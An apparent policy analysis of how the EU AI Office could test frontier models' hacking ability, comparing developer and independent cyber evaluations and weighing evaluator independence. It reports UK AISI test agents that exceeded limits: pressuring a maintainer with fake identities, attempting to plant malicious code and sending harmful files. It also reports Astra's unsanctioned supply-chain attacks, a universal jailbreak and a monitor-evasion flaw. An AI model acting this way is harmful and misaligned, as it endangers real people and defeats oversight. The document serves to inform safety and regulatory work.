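A unit of that size could probably test a few models a year thoroughly, but not every important release. That may be enough for a regulator, if companies don't know which model it will choose. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, but the possibility of an audit still makes people more careful. For the same to happen here, the Office has to carry out some tests. By early December it had not opened an evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, though nothing suggests that a shortage of testers was the main reason.

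### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

In its July 2026 Action Plan, the European Commission promised to support a new "EU evaluation capacity for AI models that must include cybersecurity". It will launch a call for organisations to set this up in 2027, and wants them to build on member states' expertise. The new body's main purpose is to test models before their release. It is to examine what a model can do and how well the developer's safeguards work, and to warn officials early about new risks.

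The Commission specified that the new body will not be a conformity assessment body. In EU product law, such a body checks whether a product meets the legal requirements, and manufacturers of some products need its certificate before selling them. The AI Act uses this system for certain high-risk AI systems but has no such certificate for general-purpose models. The new body can therefore support compliance only by supplying test results. A developer could include a good result in its Model Report, but the AI Office could still disagree with it, ask for more information or run its own test.

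This limit has some advantages. A certificate would quickly go out of date, since later testers may find greater hacking ability in the same model. It would also give the developer a strong argument in court if the Office later found the model dangerous. But a developer may ignore a bad result unless the Office acts on it.

Developers can give a model to any evaluator they like, so the new body could also obtain models before release, when the Office's legal power is doubtful. The Code of Practice gives developers a reason to do this because it calls for outside evaluators. If a developer sends the new body's report to the Office with its Model Report, officials could see independent hacking results at or soon after release. Developers will choose the new body only if its tests are good and its staff can keep secrets, and if it starts work in 2027, it will compete with evaluators who have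 years of experience.

Separately, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are preparing the platform for testing AI in cyber defence, which the Commission planned for the last quarter of 2026. Participants will arrange their own access to models, use their own tools and pay their own costs. The platform will include cyber ranges for critical infrastructure. To save money, the organisers want to adapt existing ranges, including some commercial ones, and build new ones only for sectors that have none.

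The AI Office would benefit from such ranges, especially realistic models of hospitals or power grids. But the Action Plan requires the platform to be kept apart from compliance testing, which also makes practical sense because a range's solution will soon stop being secret if dozens of companies practise on it. The Office could still borrow the basic design and change the machines, the flaws and the route through the network for its own tests, which should be cheaper than starting from scratch.

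### When a test reaches real people

A laboratory also has to spend money on containment, as a British incident in July 2026 showed. Agents under test acted against real people and organisations, and UK AISI counted 19 such actions over four days, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

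Most of them were part of one line of activity, AISI said. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and it left public offers of cooperation that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

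Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent) and 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3 percent). These are not general rates of misbehaviour, because the runs influenced one another and the testers had set up the task incorrectly in some of them, so that it appeared solvable only if the agent went beyond its limits. The setup errors don't explain every case, since agents sometimes went beyond their limits even when they had all they needed to solve the task properly.

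No agent broke out of the isolated machines into the institute's other systems, which distinguishes the case from OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The British testers had deliberately given agents internet access to let them download tools. This was common practice, as was switching off the cyber filters. The institute conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

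After the alarm, the institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. It also planned an outside review by METR and is searching the records of older tests for similar behaviour. For future tests, it is tightening control of network traffic in its ranges, and staff must now justify internet access each time. New monitoring should flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. The institute will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

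These precautions may lower scores a little, because a model with restricted internet access has fewer tools. A laboratory can offset much of this by keeping copies of common tools inside the range. It can't easily copy the whole internet, so testing some realistic attacks, such as deceiving a company's employees, will require actors or simulated people. That adds to the cost, but no regulator could defend letting a model deceive strangers to get a more accurate score.

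The AI Office would have particular responsibility for such an accident because it can order a developer to provide a model without its usual restrictions. Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU must compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. A claimant generally has to prove actual damage, a causal link and a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. A claim in the British case would probably have failed because nobody found any damage. A company that lost customer data to an agent from a Commission test would have a better claim.

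The breach would be the hardest part to prove, and much would depend on what the testers should have foreseen. Before the summer of 2026, an evaluator could argue that no agent had ever behaved like this in a test. Evaluators can no longer argue this, because UK AISI has published its mistakes. If the AI Office ran a similar test with open internet access and nobody watching, a court could well find that it had ignored a known danger. Reasonable care now probably requires at least controlled connections, live monitoring and a way to stop the test at once.

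Responsibility is less clear when several parties are involved. A company harmed by a test might sue a contractor under national law, and the contractor might reply that the Commission had approved the set-up. If the test ran on the developer's machines, the Office and the developer could each blame the other's containment. The Commission can also make a developer switch off its logging, which would make responsibility harder to establish because the developer could say it had been unable to see the agent leave. Before each test, the Office should agree in writing with the other parties who watches the network, who can stop the run and who pays for damage. It also needs someone on duty whenever the agents are working, including at night, which is difficult with about ten people.

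## How developers' results compare with independent results

The AI Office can probably test only a few models a year, so it will have to rely on developers' reports for most models. It can judge how reliable those reports are by looking at models whose hacking ability both the developer and someone else have measured, though few such cases are public. The outside results include government reports, such as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and accounts by companies that test models with the developer's help, such as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The developers' results come from system cards and similar documents, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

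Developers and independent testers almost never ran the same test, so the last column of the table shows whether their results support the same judgement of the model.

| Model | Developer's result | Independent result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI: about as good as o3 at capture-the-flag tasks; solved no range scenario unaided | XBOW: 79% on its own hacking platform, up from 55% with a mix of older models | No, probably because of the tools |
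| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind: 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 newer ones | Unnamed testers, whose findings Google DeepMind summarised | Outsiders can't tell |
| Claude Mythos Preview, finding flaws | Anthropic: thousands of unknown flaws | Epoch AI: very capable, but unclear gain over earlier models | Partly |
| Claude Mythos Preview, exploiting flaws | Carlini and colleagues: 181 Firefox exploits, against 2 for Opus 4.6 | CAISI: 57% on ExploitBench, against 38% for Opus 4.8 | Yes |
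| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI: at least one success in 14 of 15 range scenarios | UK AISI: 1 takeover in 10 attempts at The Last Ones | Yes, once scored the same way |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek: general ability close to that of models two months older | CAISI: close to a model eight months older; 32% on capture-the-flag tasks | No, because of the choice of tests |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai: no cyber results | CAISI: about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 | Nothing to compare |
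| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: broke into a hardened browser and operating system | Irregular: no success against fully hardened targets | No, perhaps because of different targets and effort |

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues explained that they put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy filtered out trivial bugs. The oldest flaw they found was 27 years old and would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than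 $20,000.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws and Anthropic kept the rest secret. For some of the secret flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of a document describing the flaw, and promised to release the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The fingerprint lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic didn't change the document. It doesn't show how serious the flaw is, or whether an older model would have missed it.

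Anthropic's evidence that many of the flaws were severe comes from 198 of the model's reports that its contractors reviewed. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if that rate held for the other reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sends its reviewers the flaws that look most severe, so the 198 were probably not a random sample and the rate may not hold.

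Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 minor crashes and never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes and took full control of ten programs.

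Even Anthropic's own figures show a much larger increase in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Firefox exploits rose about ninetyfold, while minor crashes, a rough measure of finding flaws, slightly more than doubled.

In June Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits within hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). It tested the model on flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows that became public after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have remembered them. If the claim is right, companies have much less time to install a fix before attackers can use the flaw.

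### What UK AISI and CAISI confirmed

The AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could solve hacking puzzles and take over a simulated network, whereas Anthropic had mostly described attacks on single programs. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network simulation, called The Last Ones, which supports Anthropic's general claim of a large improvement. But the institute didn't search real software for unknown flaws or repeat the Firefox experiment, so it didn't confirm the thousands of flaws or the 181 exploits that Anthropic reported.

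The institute's first results also came from a weaker version of the model than the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. Anyone who compared the institute's April scores with Anthropic's claims could have been comparing two versions with the same name.

CAISI came closer to checking the claim about exploits in July, when it published scores on ExploitBench, whose tasks are much like those in Anthropic's Firefox experiment. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and Opus 4.8 38 percent. The margins of error were about one percentage point, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

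On 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and Mythos Preview 66 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview's advantage therefore seems to have been in writing exploits more than in hacking generally. CAISI had switched off the closed models' filters but not their refusal training, so all these scores may be somewhat low.

### Epoch AI's review

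In June 2026 Epoch AI examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It combined results from about fifteen cyber tests, most of which involved writing exploits, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

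The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap appeared on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Epoch AI did its own analysis but didn't run the tests. Some of its data came from developers, including an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview exploited all 405 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). Epoch's researchers also had to make judgement calls. They treated 65 percent as full marks on ExploitGym because its makers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws allow a full exploit. They checked other values from 50 percent upwards and got similar results. CAISI's ExploitBench scores, published a month later, are reassuring because a government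 body ran the test itself.

The evidence on finding flaws was much harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded after they began using Mythos Preview. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

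The partners' reports were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that advanced models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but its claim also covered OpenAI's models. These companies had received free access, so they were not neutral.

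Other evidence suggested a smaller gain. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview worked better than the earlier tools.

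Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw was, both of which save defenders a lot of work.

Anthropic may well have found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview, but that number alone doesn't show how many Opus 4.6 would have found with the same budget. Anthropic could have measured this by running both models on OpenBSD a thousand times each.

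### OpenAI's and Google's models

The clearest case of a developer's tests understating a model is GPT-5 in 2025, which did much better on XBOW's platform.

OpenAI's and UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 are closer than they look. OpenAI reported that the model passed 14 of its 15 range scenarios (93 percent), while UK AISI found that it took over The Last Ones in only 1 of 10 attempts. But OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.9^16) of doing that, so The Last Ones would probably have counted as a pass under OpenAI's rule.

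UK AISI later reported three takeovers in ten attempts for GPT-5.5. Chance could easily explain the change from one to three, so it could also explain a difference of that size between a developer's result and an independent tester's.

The outside testers' assessments of GPT-5.5 also differed from each other. Experts at CAISI who worked with the model saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26 percent on its long attack scenarios, up from 9 percent for GPT-5.4. The two groups compared GPT-5.5 with different earlier models, and GPT-5.3-Codex had done slightly better than GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's own cyber ranges.

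Despite these differences, the outside results fit OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.5 "High" but not "Critical". In OpenAI's tests, the model found promising flaws in well-protected software but never produced a complete exploit. UK AISI thought the model might be able to attack small, weakly defended networks, and Irregular thought it lacked some skills needed for real operations, such as avoiding detection.

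The figures in OpenAI's summary of Irregular's GPT-6 Astra tests match those in Irregular's own account. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which fits poorly with OpenAI's "Critical" rating. However, OpenAI listed browsers among the products Astra had successfully attacked and did not mention that Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. That omission makes Astra look more dangerous than Irregular's results show.

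Astra had web access and helper agents when it broke into a browser in a test by OpenAI's experts, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The tests may also have targeted different products. Nobody can tell whether the two results conflict until Irregular or someone else repeats OpenAI's test on the same browser with the same resources.

Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges that Irregular rated "Hard" but only 30 percent of those it rated "Medium", so Irregular evidently finds it hard to predict what a model will struggle with. Astra's failure to solve any of the seven "Elite" challenges is therefore only modest evidence of a limit to its hacking ability.

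Google DeepMind has published fewer results that outsiders can compare. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 challenges in its older hard set but had completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. It concluded that the model had reached a warning threshold for cyber risk but not the critical level above it. Epoch AI identified the newer set as Irregular's CyScenarioBench and confirmed with Irregular that different developers' scores on it were comparable. The score of zero is therefore more credible than a score on a private test that no other developer uses.

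Outside groups tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind didn't name them. The company said the final version was not materially more capable and that the outside findings had confirmed its approach. The blog thezvi criticised the lack of names. Without them, readers can't ask the testers whether Google DeepMind summarised their work fairly.

### Chinese open-weight models

CAISI compared the results of its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation with the developer's. DeepSeek's figures indicated that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

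DeepSeek's reported scores were real, and CAISI reproduced one of them, on a science test, to check that it was running the model correctly. CAISI's results differed from DeepSeek's mostly because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, such as capture-the-flag tasks. On those tasks, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32 percent, compared with 46 percent for Opus 4.6 and 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

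CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't later choose only those on which DeepSeek did badly. However, one of its charts shows only tests on which DeepSeek trailed American models. CAISI also describes itself as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it has an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind in hacking, which is a valuable second opinion. CAISI's estimate of eight months also covered mathematics, science and software, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. In a separate estimate for hacking, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good as Opus 4.6, released in February. That four-month gap is within the British institute's range.

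Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, reported no hacking results but claimed that the model's coding ability lay roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that the model performed well below even the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. Z.ai thus overstated the model's coding ability, which attracts customers, while omitting its hacking ability, which might worry a regulator. If the AI Act's heavier duties apply to such a model, the AI Office can demand the missing results, but the developer may not have any.

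Independent results, like developers' own, can go out of date within months. In 2025, Chinese models were weaker at hacking. CAISI found that the gap between DeepSeek's best model and the best American one was largest on cyber and software tasks. It then found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's model, particularly in cyber. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had taken over a simulated company network.

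CAISI's own numbers also vary. It gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent on ExploitBench in early July, but its joint report with UK AISI two weeks later gave 24 percent. A similar gap between a developer's score and an independent one isn't enough to show that anyone has misreported.

### Tests of safeguards

Developers' assurances about safeguards have held up less well than their capability scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 followed its cyber safety policy in 93 to 98 percent of difficult test cases. Outside testers engaged by OpenAI also tried to bypass the safeguards, and OpenAI said the final version blocked every serious method they had found and verified.

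Before OpenAI settled on that final version, UK AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a single method of bypassing the safeguards that worked for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Experts needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it sent back had a configuration fault, so UK AISI couldn't check whether the changes worked, and the public had only OpenAI's claim that the final version was safer.

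Both sets of results can be accurate because OpenAI measured how often the model behaved correctly across many requests, while UK AISI looked for the best attack. UK AISI's result is more relevant to judging the risk from a determined criminal, who needs only one method that works and can use it repeatedly.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement if the tests were equally hard for both models. The refusal rate doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak for Astra, and it doesn't account for the monitoring systems that users also face.

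CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when given ten exploit-writing tasks to carry out. A developer who tested only the questions could truthfully report a high refusal rate.

OpenAI's results and independent ones appear to conflict most sharply over what Astra does without being asked. OpenAI called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it keeps more closely to what users and developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Later that month, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.

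A model could easily behave better in routine programming and worse when a forbidden attack would help it finish a task. An official who had read only OpenAI's figure would have expected the model's behavior to improve in both situations.

### Which way developers err

The disagreements in these cases came from the choice of tests, tools, versions and scoring rules, or from a developer not reporting results. None of the cases shows a developer publishing a false cyber score.

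Developers have both understated and overstated their models' abilities. OpenAI's tests understated GPT-5's hacking ability, and Z.ai left out hacking entirely. DeepSeek overstated its model's general standing, and Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws made Mythos Preview's advantage in finding them look better established than it was. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might be inflated.

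A company's incentives depend partly on how it plans to sell the model. A developer that wants to release a model to everyone benefits if it looks harmless, while one that offers a model only to selected customers has less to lose from calling it dangerous and may gain publicity and contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI both described their strongest models as at least as dangerous as outsiders found them. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, but OpenAI released Astra widely after strengthening its safeguards, so publicity can't fully explain why both companies described their models this way.

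The more worrying mistake for the AI Office is a developer rating a dangerous model as low-risk. It is hard to tell from the published cases how often this happens, because outside testers mostly choose models that already look strong. Gemini 3 Pro is the best example here of a leading closed model that its developer placed below the critical level, but the public can't examine the outside testers' work on it.

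The evidence has other weaknesses. Eight comparisons covering seven models are too few to estimate an error rate. Developers decided which version of a closed model outside testers received, how long they had access and which safeguards were in place. Several of the outside results first appeared in the developer's system card, where the developer could choose what to include. These cards do include some unflattering results, such as the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but readers can't know what the developer left out.

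The comparisons also weren't blind. A tester who has heard that a model is extraordinarily dangerous may try harder to make it succeed, and may look for mistakes in the set-up when it fails. Outside findings can also influence a developer's results. Google DeepMind used them when deciding whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached its critical level, which is sensible for safety but means that the final rating wasn't independent of them. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which is the best protection in any of these cases, but its staff could still read the developers' scores first.

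### A study that would settle the question

A better study would start with a list of all the advanced models released in the EU over a year and choose some at random, because developers could otherwise volunteer the models they were most confident about. Before release, each developer would give a third party its results, its risk rating and a fingerprint of the exact version it had tested. The laboratory would receive that version but not the results.

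It would then run three tests on each model:

- The developer's own test with the developer's tools, settings and token budget, to see whether the reported score holds up.
- The same test with the laboratory's best tools and a larger budget, to see how much ability the developer missed.
- A private test that the developer had never seen, to see whether the developer's choice of test had changed the conclusion.

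The laboratory would need the developer's instructions for the first test but not its scores. It would write down beforehand how large a difference counts as disagreement, and give its own risk rating under the developer's definitions before the third party revealed the developer's results. It would then publish every comparison, leaving out only details that could help attackers.

The laboratory would compare how well models find flaws by giving a new model and an older one the same budget and programs. Experts would then judge the reported flaws without knowing which model had found them. Comparing the two models on one program would cost about $40,000 in computing, based on the price Anthropic paid for its OpenBSD runs.

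The AI Office could run a version of this study for models already on sale. It already receives developers' results in Model Reports, so it would only have to keep those reports from the testers. A study of models before their release would need the developers' cooperation.

The study would also need to test enough models. Suppose developers underrate one model in five, and the laboratory always recognises the mistake. With 15 models, the study would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one underrated model. If it caught none, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 30 models, that limit would be about 10 percent.

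## Outside evaluators, who pays them and how independent they are

Until someone runs such a study, the AI Office has to judge an outside evaluator's results partly by the evaluator's relationship with the developer. The evaluator may depend on the developer for money, permission to publish or access to its next model.

### Who chooses, pays and edits

Several arrangements fall between a developer's own tests and a regulator's. A developer can engage an evaluator, as OpenAI did with Irregular, or a law can require the developer to hire an auditor. In an embedded assessment, the developer gives outsiders a desk, a company laptop and access to its staff. The Commission can also appoint its own experts for an evaluation under Article 92.

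| Outsider | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sees the raw results | Who can change the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator engaged by the developer | Developer | Usually the developer, though some work unpaid | Evaluator; under the Code, the developer only with permission | Depends on the contract |
| Auditor required by Illinois law | Developer | Presumably the developer | Developer, and the auditor as far as it gets access | Presumably only the auditor |
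| Embedded assessor | So far, the developer | Depends on the agreement | Both | Assessor, but the developer may black out passages |
| Expert appointed by the Commission | Commission | Commission | Experts and the Commission | Commission, not the developer |

In the first three cases, the developer chooses its own evaluator. An evaluator who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient, even if unpaid. An unpaid evaluator whose text the developer can rewrite may also be less independent than a paid one with full control over the text, although payment gets most of the attention.

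### The Code's rule on external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested, in this case hacking, as well as experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect trade secrets. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their inputs and the model's outputs, which keeps their hacking tasks private. The Commission can protect the tasks in its own tests in a similar way, by having logging switched off.

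A signatory can skip the external test in two situations. One is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risk has already been found acceptable. This exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of an old model, but a new flagship model should rarely qualify, since flagship models keep getting better at hacking. However, the developer makes the comparison, largely from its own tests. If those tests understate the model's hacking ability, the developer can also skip the external test that might have revealed the mistake.

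The other exception applies when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Experienced evaluators are scarce, but the developer also writes the terms of the call, and a low fee or an impossible deadline would keep most of them away. The developer has to explain in its Model Report why there was no external evaluation, so the AI Office could ask to see those terms.

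The appendix doesn't settle who pays the evaluator or whether the developer may edit the report. In July 2026, the European Commission promised to propose criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code and to clarify what qualifications they need. It set a date of 2027 for the planned EU evaluation capacity but gave no date for the criteria.

The criteria could do a lot of good with little effort by requiring every external report to state what the evaluator was paid, how long it had, which version it tested and what the developer changed in the report. They can't simply copy the rule for the Commission's own experts, which covers their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, because an evaluator engaged under the Code nearly always gets the model through such a contract.

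### A yearly audit in Illinois

An Illinois law of 2026, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

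A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require. For example, if the framework requires fifty attempts at a simulated network for each major model, the auditor can find from the records that the company made only twenty. But if the framework requires only "appropriate testing", the auditor has little to check, and a company with a weak test can pass. Stelling and colleagues gave the published frameworks low marks, which suggests that this will happen often.

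A yearly audit is also slow for this purpose. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December, so an audit the following summer would examine decisions about models that customers had already replaced. It would still help find habits, such as regularly starting hacking tests too late to act on the results.

### How much an audit can assure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, along with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both are based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

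AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the developers closest to the state of the art to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are more demanding and are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

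An auditor testing hacking ability at AAL-1 might run good tests but would still have to trust the developer that customers got the same model. At AAL-2, the auditor should be able to look through the internal test records and notice, for example, that the company had run five hacking tests and published only the three most favourable. Only something like AAL-4 would rule out the developer having secretly trained the model to fail the tests. Outside results on hacking seldom come with an assurance level, so a reader of a system card can easily think an AAL-1 result provides more assurance than it does.

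Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs. An "auditor of auditors" would accredit the firms and could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that has overseen company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they would benefit from the demand. But their proposals on financial ties would also restrict those organisations.

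### METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, its system card included a summary by METR, which is as well known for its independence as any evaluator in the field. METR also published the summary itself (METR, 2026), with an opening note explaining that the agreement was unpaid. According to the note, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

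METR had API access to the model for 10 business days, half of what the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and could read the model's reasoning. But it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of an internal team. It also drew on what it knew of earlier models and ran a few tests of its own.

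All of this concerned the model's ability to do AI research. The system card names METR, but METR did not assess hacking or check Anthropic's cyber results.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic abused its right to edit. METR could presumably have refused to sign a text it disagreed with. But readers can't compare the draft with the final version, and an evaluator who expects the company to read the draft may word it more mildly. METR at least told readers about the arrangement, whereas Google DeepMind did not name the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro.

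In November METR (2026) published its summary for the next model, Mythos 5.2, on the same terms. METR received no payment, and Anthropic had an opportunity to edit the summary.

### What METR could publish with deeper access

METR has also worked with Anthropic on other terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. For a second review, in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or black out any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic blacked out nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but did not change any of their conclusions.

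In November METR published a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time after seeing extensive internal data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the text, and METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

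METR had learned fairly little for Mythos 5.1, and readers could see roughly what that was. In November it knew far more, but readers had to trust it on most of the important evidence. That may well be a good trade, since METR has less reason than Anthropic to play down a danger, but METR's independence matters more when the public has to trust it instead of the company.

The deeper access also changed a conclusion. Using the same internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public model would have struggled to reach either conclusion.

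The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

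The objection about authority is right because METR can publish a criticism but can't make Anthropic act on it, and Anthropic controls next year's access. The objection about friendship is harder to judge. METR's findings in May and November show that it will contradict Anthropic in public, but nobody outside can know whether a stranger would have contradicted it more sharply.

### Assessors inside the company

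An embedded assessor gets roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws found, in which changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from another source, so the monitors mostly ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

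In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI. They spent six days on site. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The companies then made larger promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that the company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar commitment. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic made its promise only days after withholding Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. She thinks regulators should do the work that now depends on a developer's good faith.

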